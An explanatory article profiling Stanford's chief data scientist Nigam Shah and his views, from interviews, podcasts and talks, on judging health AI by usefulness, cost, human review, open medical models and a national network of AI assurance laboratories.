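# Nigam Shah's interviews, podcasts and talks on health AI

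## Who Nigam Shah is and what he tells reporters about useful AI

Nigam Shah is a professor of medicine at Stanford University and the first chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, which runs the university's hospitals and clinics. He earned a medical degree from Baroda Medical College in India in 1999 and a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University in 2005, and joined the Stanford faculty in 2011. Those dates come from HLTH Forward Podcast's *Better Data. Better Care*, whose host says Shah turned from orthopaedic surgery to research in the year the Human Genome Project drew worldwide attention. His first work in AI was called "application of reasoning", according to *Nigam Shah on Clinical Changemakers podcast*, a notice from Stanford's department of biomedical data science (DBDS).

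Stanford Health Care made Shah its chief data scientist on 1 March 2022. Armitage (2022) reported in *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist* that he wanted an algorithm to support every decision but not to make every decision, and that he thought the hospital should not use AI at all in some situations. He has also co-founded three companies, which have raised over $100 million between them according to Shah Lab's *Dr. Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD*, and a consultation service he started at Stanford became the company Atropos Health. He therefore has a stake in the success of medical AI, even though he has doubts about it.

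Since 2022, Shah has discussed his views in press interviews, on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast, around Stanford's RAISE Health symposium and its plan for national testing laboratories, and in several talks and podcasts in 2025 and 2026. He says in the press interviews that a hospital should judge a model by the good that comes from acting on its output, and the rest of his views depend on this idea.

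### What he means by useful

The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review interviewed Shah in his first months in the job for *‘Whenever there’s chaos, there’s opportunity,’ says Stanford Health Care chief data scientist*. He said people were asking whether AI was fair, would widen disparities or would put anyone out of work, but very few places, if any, were asking whether AI-guided care would bring any value. He was spending those months trying to show that it could.

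He had a count to back this up, though the article garbled it. Becker's described an analysis of assessments of 15 AI models. In fact Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, combined 15 reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what developers ought to disclose about a model. The checklists yielded 220 distinct items. More than half concerned the model itself, Shah told Becker's, four concerned fairness, and none concerned usefulness. The correct version helps his argument, since it puts the gap in the checklists themselves. Even a developer who filled in every line would never have had to say what the model was good for. (Few came close. Lu and colleagues, Shah among them, also checked the documentation of 12 models that one vendor had in use, and the median model covered 39% of the items.)

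Shah spelled out the alternative that June in *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A model produces a probability, which matters only if it leads someone to act. Usefulness therefore depends on the quality of the prediction, on whether the hospital has a policy and the staff to act on it, and on whether the action does more good than harm. His easy case is the standard equation for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It predicts well, most institutions have a rule for the risk level at which to prescribe statins, statins are plentiful, and most people who take them benefit.

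Putting a model to use is harder when the action takes people's time, because a shortage of staff can cancel a gain in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 100 hospital patients a day, ranked by risk, and 70 of the flags are right. The team that acts on the flags can see 20 patients a day. It starts at the top of the list, where the model is most reliable, and 18 of the 20 patients it sees need the visit. The hospital then buys a better model that gets 85 of every 100 flags right. If the improvement is further down the list, the team still helps 18 patients a day, because it never reaches the 15 extra correct flags. Adding a second team of the same size and keeping the old model would nearly double the number of patients helped.

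Accuracy can still matter. A team that picked its 20 patients at random from the list would help 14 a day with the old model and 17 with the new one. But a hospital can't tell from an accuracy score alone which situation it is in. Shah's superior at Stanford, chief information and digital officer Michael Pfeffer, has given the same warning about scanning every patient for a disease. In remarks that Patient Safety Learning quotes, he says the scan costs a lot and achieves little if the hospital has no appointments for the people found to have the disease.

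Shah says in the Stanford HAI article that most of the inequities people want to fix arise from the action taken on a prediction, not from the prediction itself. A model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment may be equally accurate for every ethnic group. The clinic can then double-book the slot or offer the patient a lift, and those two responses may treat different groups very differently.

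### The advance care planning project

Shah's usual example is advance care planning, a conversation in which a seriously ill patient says what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Doctors tend to put it off. Shah's team built a model that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die within 12 months, so that staff would know whom to approach.

The team first asked whether the conversations were worth their cost. According to Stanford HAI, a conversation with a patient whom the model had correctly picked out saved about $8,400, and one with a patient who did not need it cost about $3,300. Shah said roughly that being right one time in three is enough to break even. The exact point is 3,300 divided by the sum of the two figures, or 28%. The model did much better than that on past patients, since 60% of those it flagged had died within the year. On the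 generous assumption that everyone in that 60% would have benefited from the conversation, the hospital saves a net $3,700 or so per flagged patient.

In practice, Shah said, achieving that benefit might take 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours, and patients go home in the meantime. So the team simulated 500 hospital days with limited staff and early discharges. They found that following up just half of the discharged patients as outpatients would achieve 75% of the benefit. This changed how the hospital should use the model, though the model itself was the same. Without the simulation, he said, the hospital might simply have enlarged its inpatient team, which was poor value.

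Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023), a case study written for an industry award, lists Shah among the project's leads and describes what happened in practice. In 2018 Stanford started training 800 clinicians to use a structured conversation guide, but the number of recorded conversations stayed low. It then hired care coaches, lay people who contact patients and discuss everything except prognosis. Recorded conversations increased, but doctors did not stay engaged, and the coaches spent hours searching charts for eligible patients. Stanford then began using a related model, which predicts survival in metastatic cancer, to identify patients. From June 2020, doctors in two cancer clinics received an email every Sunday night listing the coming week's patients, with those the model predicted would live two years or less at the top.

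In the pilot group, 25.1% of patients completed advance care planning, compared with 3.7% across the whole oncology service. The pilot clinics got the coaches and the model together, so the difference doesn't show how much the model added. Stanford describes the AI as one part of a wider system of people and software, and Shah shares that view.

Shah told Becker's about two precautions. A person always decided whether the conversation took place, so the algorithm had no autonomy. The hospital also kept the risk threshold secret from front-line staff, so that nobody would change other treatment after seeing a probability of death. That secrecy cannot have been complete, because the Sunday e-mails showed the cancer doctors each patient's predicted survival in bands. Stanford told those doctors not to base treatment decisions on the predictions.

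Shah was still using the project as an example in April 2025, on Health Data Movers' podcast *QuickHITs*. According to the publisher's description, he told listeners to understand the workflow and how much work the staff can take on before deploying any model.

### Testing the car without the driver

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the Becker's interview and changed what reporters and podcast hosts asked about. It runs on a large language model, which learns from text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and answer questions. On Stanford Medcast (2023), the medical school's podcast for practising doctors, Shah said the two biggest challenges in bringing ChatGPT into clinical medicine were that "we don't have a strategy to evaluate it" and that there was no strategy to spot and remedy its errors.

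Researchers were giving language models medical licensing exams and reporting that the models passed. Shah compared this with how a country makes driving safe. Only the person takes the written test, the car goes through crash tests, and then the two take a road test together. Medical exams are designed for human candidates, who bring a great deal that the exams never check, so a model's pass is little evidence of how a doctor and the model will perform together on a ward. Shah thought the field put far too much effort into building models and "writing cartoonish papers", and far too little into checking whether a model in use delivered what its maker had promised.

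The complaint still holds. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, researchers argued that evaluations still relied too heavily on question-and-answer tests. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that a JAMA summit of more than sixty experts, including Shah, described how little structure exists to check that AI tools are safe and effective. In January 2026, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere found that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations, according to Stanford Medicine (2026). Experts told Axios (2026) in March that the remedy is to study AI tools together with the people who use them, as in the road test.

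One of his predictions on the same podcast has done less well. Shah expected language models to prove themselves sooner at summarising, where the source text constrains the model, than at generating, where "all bets are off". Then a Stanford team had models summarise patients' medical histories and compared the results with a doctor's version. The best result still had an error rate of 35%, Shah said in KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, and a summary that leaves out the one word "fever" is a problem. The models in that test are now about two years old and newer ones are far stronger, so the figure is a poor guide to today's tools, but it does show why he wanted tools tested before adoption, even for the uses he favoured.

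### What it costs

Shah's best-known remark on cost also comes from the January 2025 KFF article. He said everybody thinks AI will help with access and capacity and improve care, "but if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" The 20% was hypothetical, and he did not estimate the actual figure.

In the article, Shah worried about how much labour it takes to keep AI working. The article opens with an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania, similar to Stanford's own project, that prompts cancer doctors to talk about end-of-life wishes. During the covid-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study that found the fault, said the algorithm failed to prompt the conversation hundreds of times. Catching such a decline takes staff, and Shah said that auditing two models at Stanford for fairness and reliability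 took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. Some experts suggested having AI monitor the AI, with a person overseeing both. Shah was unimpressed and asked, "How many more people are we going to need?"

The audit figure comes to about three weeks of one person's full-time work, or a week and a half per model, which a hospital can manage. The eight to ten months are a more serious problem, because a model can drift a long way in that time, and a hospital with dozens of models has to keep repeating the audit.

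Payment is probably a bigger driver of cost than upkeep. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024), Shah and his co-authors argued that the American way of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI rewards uses that are likely to raise the total cost of care. They proposed evaluation before and after deployment, shared standards for assessment, and business models that let a tool cover its own cost without raising the total. Shah has since said more bluntly, on the HLTH Forward podcast, that most AI in American health care today serves billing and prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment), not patients.

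Forecasts differ on whether AI will raise or lower health spending. City Journal cites a 2023 study from McKinsey and the National Bureau of Economic Research which estimated that widespread adoption could cut annual US health spending by 5 to 10%. Axios' *Future of Health Care* newsletter summarised a more recent projection in which costs rise first, because AI finds more disease and so increases demand for treatment. In that projection, the extra spending totals $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s, and costs fall only once payment depends on outcomes. Both forecasts could be right if the savings arrive late. Shah's usefulness analysis describes the same mechanism behind the rise in costs, since every flag creates work for somebody.

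Shah nonetheless told Becker's that hospitals should already be using AI for scheduling, intake and billing. He said medicine has no choice but to use AI in the long run because the United States has only about a million physicians, each takes more than a decade to train, and the population is ageing. The physician Robert Wachter similarly told Tradeoffs (2026) that the health system's needs are too large to meet without AI. It is still unclear whether AI lets the same staff care for more patients (productivity) or only saves them some effort (efficiency), a distinction Shah drew later.

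### The human in the loop

Hospitals and vendors usually respond to worries about error by promising a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. Shah told the health news site STAT that the phrase is "basically a get out of jail free card". Stanford DBDS's *Nigam Shah cited in two STAT articles* includes the fuller quotation, in which he called human review a stop-gap that lets companies continue while they postpone questions about trust, liability, how the tool performs in different populations, and what happens when an algorithm guides the work.

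Shah had kept a human in the loop for advance care planning and presented it as a precaution, but the two positions are compatible. In that project, the person was going to hold the conversation anyway, so leaving the decision with them added no work. A doctor who has to proofread every summary or draft a machine produces takes on a new task. If he has to check everything the tool does, Shah said on Stanford Medcast, "it's not really offloading me".

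There are still good reasons for human review. Models make mistakes, Shah's 35% among them, a doctor who has just examined the patient knows things that are not in the record, and somebody has to answer for the decision. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The case for removing the doctor relies on how well AI does at separate tasks. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA in 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or physician-AI teams. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urged caution, citing medicine's decades of quality improvement, in which hospitals identified processes associated with good outcomes and measured those processes.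 Doing well at a diagnostic task is a process in this sense, and does not by itself prove that patients end up healthier.

Doctors who review AI output miss mistakes. A 2025 STAT newsletter, *Doctors didn't catch AI's mistakes. What does that mean for human-in-the-loop?*, discussed this failure and the companies' long habit of passing liability for AI errors to doctors, which is close to what Shah had alleged. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026), a law paper, cites a growing body of empirical research showing that physicians are poorly prepared to act as reviewers. In a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues blamed time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer). They argued that review often shrinks to a cursory approval, in a passage reproduced in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026). The viewpoint is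 an argued essay that explains the failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

Good tools may make this worse. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) recounts the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking Wachter whether it is fair to make a physician the safeguard against a system that was right the last 20 times, when the physician is the one patients will sue. Another article in BMJ Future Health (2026) discusses recent studies that contradict the old rule in medical informatics that a person with a computer outperforms either alone. Many of the doctors in those studies had never used advanced generative AI, however, and practice might narrow the gap.

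Shah proposes dividing the work differently. His colleague Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist, arrives in the morning to 100 or more X-rays from the night before. Shah would have an algorithm remove those that are certainly normal, so that Langlotz reads only the remaining 40 or so. A hospital can test an algorithm with such a narrow job. It can run the algorithm on the last thousand X-rays, count the mistakes, check whether they fall on particular groups of patients or particular machines, and decide what error rate it will accept.

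Shah spoke of being "100% sure" that an X-ray is normal, but no algorithm will give a hospital that certainty. Some disease will be missed on X-rays that no doctor has looked at, so someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable and take responsibility for them. Shah accuses others of postponing this question of liability. Payment is another obstacle, because hospitals generally could not bill for a reading that no doctor had made. In 2023, Shah knew of one exception, an AI system that checks retinal scans on its own, with each scan billed at $85.

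## Productivity and control of AI models on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast

Payment came up again on NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a podcast that Raj Manrai and Andy Beam host for the medical journal NEJM AI. The episode with Shah, *Translational AI in Medicine*, came out on 15 May 2024, but one of the hosts remarks that ChatGPT is only a year old, which puts the recording around the end of 2023. When Shah talks about language models, he means GPT-4 and the other models of that time.

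Shah described his job as "to bring AI into clinical use safely, ethically, and cost effectively". He suggested taking 100 or 500 companies that sell medical AI and adding up their estimates of their total markets. He said he would not be surprised if the sum exceeded the entire cost of American health care.

Shah sorts the uses of AI into the science of medicine, the practice of medicine (diagnosing and treating people) and the delivery of care, which includes billing and messages. Stanford's projects focused more on delivery because of the law and the hospital's tolerance for risk. Software that produces a bill is much easier to deploy than software that makes a diagnosis. Shah wanted to go further, since he thought AI could improve access to care only by taking over parts of what doctors, nurses and pharmacists do. So he had his hospital team work on projects that might produce results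 in one to three years, and his university lab on problems five to ten years out.

### Efficiency and productivity

Shah used an example to explain a drawback of starting with office work. A doctor gets 200 messages a day from patients and answers them at home between eight and ten in the evening. If an AI system answers all of them instead, the doctor has the evening free, which is a huge gain in efficiency. But patients get the same replies as before, and nobody who was waiting for an appointment gets one. The hospital also has to pay for the software, so it spends more to provide the same care and its productivity goes down.

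In an invented example, a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the clinic spends $2,000 a day on salaries and rooms, or $100 a visit. Software at $20 a day raises the cost to $101 a visit, and one extra patient a week would bring it back to $100. The software costs about $5,000 a year, so if replacing a doctor costs $250,000, it would also pay for itself by lowering the doctor's yearly chance of quitting by two percentage points.

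Shah granted that less burnout and turnover could produce a marginal gain. But he complained that companies and the press assume efficiency will turn into productivity, when often it doesn't. In the example, some of the free time will go to patients only if a manager and a doctor agree to it, and a doctor who has just got her evenings back may well refuse.

Hospitals buy such tools anyway because their staff ask for them. Shah said he tries to listen to clinicians and also to look for the problem behind the one they describe, since people asked what they need will request "faster horses that poop less". The inbox was a pressing problem for Stanford's 15,000 employees, but he thought a new doctoral student who hoped to improve care for a billion people should probably work on something else.

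### What happened when Stanford tried it

Stanford had already tested AI-drafted replies to patient messages when Shah spoke. The results were still under review, and he said only that the amount of work had not changed much but clinicians felt happier and better supported. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported the results that March.

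For five weeks in July and August 2023, GPT-4 drafted replies to messages inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, tests and bills. Clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. Garcia and colleagues analysed 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, and compared the pilot with an earlier five-week period. Messages that needed a reply took an average of 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 73 people who filled in surveys before and after, scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 for mental workload and from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4 for exhaustion.

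So Shah had summarised the results correctly, but it is doubtful that the drafts alone made staff happier. The average clinician used a draft for 20% of the replies that had one available, but this average counts people who answered few messages as much as people who answered hundreds. Across all these replies, the share was about 14%, and the average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks. Using fewer than two drafts a week seems unlikely to have cut anyone's mental workload by nearly a quarter. The people who answered the surveys may have used more, and perhaps reading a draft helps even if the doctor then writes something else. But the study had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the novelty of the tool, or the knowledge of being studied, may have improved the scores.

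Opinions differed a lot by job. Pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts and liked the tool, while the few nurses there used 11% and mostly would not recommend it. One clinician said the tool had drafted almost a whole letter in response to a refill request that needed only one short sentence.

Later trials have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always edited those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened. Today's models would write better drafts than GPT-4 did, but somebody still has to check them. Garcia and colleagues also pointed out that each draft costs money and that the expense could be substantial over millions of messages, and they had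 found no time savings in their own trial to offset it.

### The five-dollar visit

One of the hosts wondered whether chasing productivity would make doctors miserable by having them produce more in the same job. Shah said it depended on what the hospital counted. If it counted relative value units, which American insurers use to price doctors' work, "we could destroy morale in six months". He would rather count how many people's primary care needs the system meets for each dollar it spends.

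Shah said a primary care visit costs $150 or $250 and asked why nobody was trying to provide one for $5. He blamed the way payment works. Companies go after existing budgets, and no health system has a budget for $5 visits. The closest thing he knew of was an unstaffed walk-in pod that offered five or ten basic services for $99 a month.

The host replied that a five-dollar visit couldn't pay for a doctor, so primary care doctors seemed headed for extinction. Shah disagreed. He said that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, that more people drove others for a living after the car than before it, and that doctors' work would change too. He said that if a computer managed insulin doses better than he did, patients should go to the computer. He also saw no point in having a doctor sign off on every statin prescription during a shortage of doctors, since "nobody ever got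 addicted to statins".

The comparison with bank tellers has become less convincing over time. Teller numbers grew for decades alongside cash machines, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But teller employment in the United States has fallen a long way since the late 2000s, as customers moved to online banking and stopped visiting branches. A visit with no staff is more like online banking than a cash machine.

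The shortage of doctors is a better argument for Shah's view. If many people can't get an appointment now, cheap automated visits could go to them first, and doctors would still have plenty of patients. How long that lasts depends on how much of the remaining work AI can do.

### Whether medicine needs its own models

Much of the episode was about *Creation and adoption of large language models in medicine*, a 2023 JAMA article by Shah, Entwistle and Pfeffer. Its argument starts from the first step in making a chatbot, which is training a model to predict the next word. Shah said that if the only two sentences in the world were "Where are we going?" and "Where are we at?", the chance of "going" coming after "Where are we" would be one in two. A language model does the same sort of calculation over trillions of sentences.

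That alone doesn't produce useful answers. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, early versions of GPT might respond with another request, such as "Explain gravity to a six-year-old." People then had to show the model good answers or pick the best of several it had written. Developers call this stage instruction tuning.

Shah thought medicine had skipped both steps. The models had not learned from patient records, and no one had taught them what a good summary of a record looks like, "and then we expect it to work". He wanted developers to train models on medical textbooks and reference works such as UpToDate, and then on records, in roughly the order a medical student learns. He also made the case in an interview with JAMA's editor in chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo. The recording, JAMA's *AI and Clinical Practice*, lists a companion piece headlined "Clinical AI Tools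 Must Be Fed the Right Data".

The hosts first objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and that it might have included patient records. Shah conceded this and said he could speak only for public models such as Meta's Llama. Their second, more serious objection was that a model trained on hospital records might learn how to bill, because hospitals keep those records largely to get paid. What the records contain can be only loosely related to how ill the patient is.

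Shah answered that those records are ideal for a billing model. For a model that practises medicine, he would start with textbooks and guidelines and add only records that show good treatment, "care as it should be, not care as it is". Somebody would have to judge which of millions of records show good care, and doctors often disagree about that. He did not say who would do it or what it would cost.

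The evidence at the time supported his view. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared ways for a hospital to process clinical notes and found that small models trained for clinical text did substantially better than much larger general models given only instructions and examples. By October 2025, the advantage had shifted. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions, although the researchers still saw a strong case for models built for particular emergency-department tasks.

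*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two products that many clinicians use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 1,000 items. The general models did better. One reviewer of the first draft complained of "fundamental flaws" in its design but accepted that the basic observation might be right. Nature Medicine published a later version as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026). The dispute continued after publication, and Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, considers the effect on patients a more critical question than which model scores higher.

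That comparison counts against the idea that a medical label makes a product better. It says less about Shah's proposal, because the two products answer questions from medical literature and neither is a model raised on textbooks and carefully chosen records. Nor did it test how well models summarise a patient's record, the task he was complaining about. (His group later helped to build MedHELM, a set of benchmarks for such everyday work.)

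General models do best in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Science that October. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order. Most medical AI receives all the facts of a case at once. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. All the patients were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a real hospital would send the hardest cases to specialists. Microsoft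 plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

MAI-DxO runs on general models from other companies. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on it, describes how one model plays a panel of doctors, including one who keeps track of the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right and ordered $7,850 of tests per case, compared with 81.9% and $4,735 when it used the panel.

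One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

On the podcast, Shah said the field was failing to ask what systems it should build around a language model, and whether it needed one giant model for everything. Microsoft's results suggest he was right to care about the surrounding system, which cut the cost of tests by 40%. They also suggest he underrated giant models, since o3 was already good at diagnosis without specialist training.

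### Who should control the models

Shah also wanted medical models because he was concerned about who controls AI, and better general models don't remove that concern. He asked why doctors and hospitals should be "hostage" to technology companies that keep their models closed. (Microsoft is one of the podcast's sponsors.) When the hosts asked how nervous people should be about two large companies dominating AI, he said they should be very nervous and compared the situation to letting two foreign countries run the national electric grid.

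He suggested that ten health systems and the five leading medical publishers train a model on the medical literature, then on selected records, and release it to the public. Alternatively, three big insurers could fund an open model for billing and patient messages, since they end up paying for everything. Hospitals would no longer have to pay for a technology company's spending on abilities they never use. A model that answers patients' messages doesn't need to be able to draw a unicorn, he said, particularly if leaving that out makes it ten times cheaper.

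The cost of running a model may matter less than he expected. In Microsoft's 2025 experiments, computing cost about 15 cents a case, compared with thousands of dollars for tests. But a vendor can charge a hospital far more than what the computing costs, especially if the hospital has no other supplier. An open model would at least give the hospital an alternative.

The hosts doubted that hospitals would pool their data, and one asked why they had not already done so if sharing was such a good idea. Shah said hospitals used to get nothing for sharing, but would now get a model they could use. This is a weak answer, because a hospital that shared nothing could use a public model too, though contributors might get one that suits them better. According to *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025), models tuned on one institution's records can do much worse at another, so each hospital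 has a reason to want its own patients represented. Nobody on the podcast brought up privacy, though language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and no one can withdraw a public model once people have downloaded it.

The other host agreed with the vision but could not see how to carry it out, and thought it would take something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Shah answered that America needed a shock like Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that spurred the US space programme, because American institutions hate coming second.

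The hosts also pointed out that ChatGPT had become popular because it was a website anyone could use, and asked who would build and support an equivalent for open models. Shah agreed that open models lacked such a service. His lab had just released two open models, but researchers needed considerable engineering work to get such models running. He named PubMed, the US government's search engine for medical papers, as a precedent for a free public service, and thought one for open models could start at universities.

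Since then, the Mayo Clinic, a large health system, has pooled its data with a technology company instead. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a health care model that the company is developing with Mayo's clinical data and expertise. This is close to the training Shah recommended, but Mayo still relies on a technology company, which he wanted hospitals to stop doing.

### Knowing when nothing is wrong

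Near the end, the hosts asked what patients could safely use language models for. Shah's first suggestion was to have them explain what happened at an appointment. During a health scare in 2021, he would think of about five more questions after each visit. As a faculty member he could email the surgeon, but he could have found most of the answers in a surgery textbook. He would next add simple matters such as adjusting a statin dose.

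After that, Shah wanted tools that could tell people they do not need a doctor. Parents of young children, for example, often panic over something that turns out to be harmless. The tool would only have to recognise when there is no problem and refer everyone else to a doctor, so it would not need to match a doctor at diagnosis. He proposed the same division of labour for X-rays. Shah complained that computer scientists prefer "horse racing a clinician" to building such a gatekeeper.

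Microsoft's contest between AI and physicians, reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, is the sort of race Shah meant. None of the 304 journal cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often the system finds disease that isn't there.

A gatekeeper could improve productivity where drafted messages did not. Suppose 1,000 parents ask about a child with a fever, and ten of the children are seriously ill. If the tool correctly reassures 600 families, doctors have 400 children to see instead of 1,000. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the tool, because one that reassured everybody would be right 99% of the time and miss all ten sick children. A hospital would need to know how many of the seriously ill children it turns away. To be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the hospital would have to test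 it on about 300 such children with no misses. At ten per thousand, that means following up about 30,000 enquiries.

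## The RAISE Health symposium and the plan for national testing laboratories

On 14 May 2024, the day before the NEJM AI podcast episode came out, Shah told the first RAISE Health symposium at Stanford what it would cost to test medical AI properly. Stanford's medical school and hospitals run RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) with Stanford HAI. Stanford Medicine describes the initiative's purpose as guiding the responsible use of AI in research, education and patient care.

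Nearly 4,000 people attended the half-day event, according to Stanford University's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI’s role in medicine*. Jesse Ehrenfeld, president of the American Medical Association, told them that adoption of any digital health tool depends on four questions: whether it works at all, whether it works in the hospital that wants to use it, who will pay, and who is liable. Shah estimated how much it would cost to answer the first two questions.

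### The $138 billion estimate

"Doing the science right for one model takes about 10 years," Shah said. He then supposed that each of 123 residency and fellowship programmes, which train doctors in a specialty, wanted to test and deploy one model with the same care and check it at "every one of our sites". That would cost $138 billion. "We can't afford it," he said. Jain and colleagues put the American health IT budget at about $46 billion, a third of that.

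Shah does not seem to have published the calculation behind the total, and it is not in the slides for his 2024 lecture *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*. Dividing the total by 123 gives $1.12 billion per model. Shah and three co-authors wrote in Stanford HAI's *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (2022) that developing, deploying and maintaining a model for a single clinical task can cost upward of $200,000. At $200,000 a site, $1.12 billion would cover about 5,600 sites, which is close to the number of hospitals in the United States. So Shah may have assumed that every programme's model would go through the whole process at every American hospital.

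If so, the total depends mainly on the assumptions that every hospital tests every model and that the last test costs as much as the first. Neither is realistic. A children's hospital has no use for a model that predicts dementia, and a hospital testing a model that others have already tested can borrow their code and methods. If repeat tests cost a tenth as much, the total would drop to about $14 billion.

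The ten years may come from Shah's own experience, since one of his lecture slides lists 13 steps in making a model useful, with dates between October 2015 and April 2023. They may not be part of the dollar calculation. A test that long would be a problem even if it were free, because the model would be obsolete by the end.

Shah concluded that hospitals had to find a way to do good science on a large scale. He said the people who know how to test rigorously and the people who know how to do things at scale work in different places, so they need to form partnerships. At the symposium, Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine suggested that government could contribute public credibility, academic medical centres legitimacy, and companies technical expertise and computing time.

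Sharing the tests could save a lot of money. If 30 laboratories each tested all 123 models at $200,000 per test, they would spend $738 million, or about half a per cent of Shah's figure. But a hospital benefits only if a result from elsewhere holds for its own patients, and sometimes it doesn't. Epic, a leading seller of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), the model scored far below what Epic had advertised when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Stanford HAI notes that Epic then began retraining the model on each hospital's own data before deployment.

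### What the laboratories would do

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, which JAMA published online in December 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way to share the work. They wrote that the country had no public mechanism for evaluating health AI objectively and tracking its consequences in care. There was plenty of guidance on how to test a model, but a gap in applying it. Researchers had run many trials of AI models, but each trial used its own criteria, so the models were hard to compare.

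Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that Shah and his co-authors thought some kinds of AI model fell outside regulation but needed equally rigorous testing, including models for early detection of disease, billing and scheduling. Even authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may offer little assurance. Jain and colleagues cite a study which found that almost half of the AI tools authorised by the agency had not been clinically validated.

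The proposed network would include public and private laboratories, which would test models from electronic health record vendors, other companies and hospitals themselves. John Halamka, the article's second author and president of Mayo Clinic Platform, described the work in Halamka and Cerrato (2024), *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*. A laboratory would measure a model's accuracy, look for bias, including in particular groups of patients, and study how easily people could use the model. It would also simulate what would happen if a hospital acted on the model's output, given the hospital's policies and staffing. Shah's team had done this analysis for advance care planning when it simulated 500 hospital days. The network would keep monitoring the model after a hospital started using it.

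The laboratories would publish their findings in a national registry open to anyone. They could also help developers fix faults such as bias, but a laboratory that did so would then be evaluating its own work when it tested the repaired model.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and companies, took up the plan. Brian Anderson, its chief executive and another of Shah's co-authors, wanted about 30 laboratories across the country. In Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, he compared them to Consumer Reports, which tests household products. Each model would get something like a nutrition label, and the laboratories would test it on data representing the range of patients in a region. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* explains that an algorithm trained on patients in Boston may not work in Santa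 Fe.

Shah and his co-authors considered other arrangements, such as laboratories run by the government, by companies or by each hospital. Halamka and Cerrato thought that small hospitals could not afford their own laboratories, and that it would be ethically awkward for large AI developers to run one. The JAMA article therefore proposed starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

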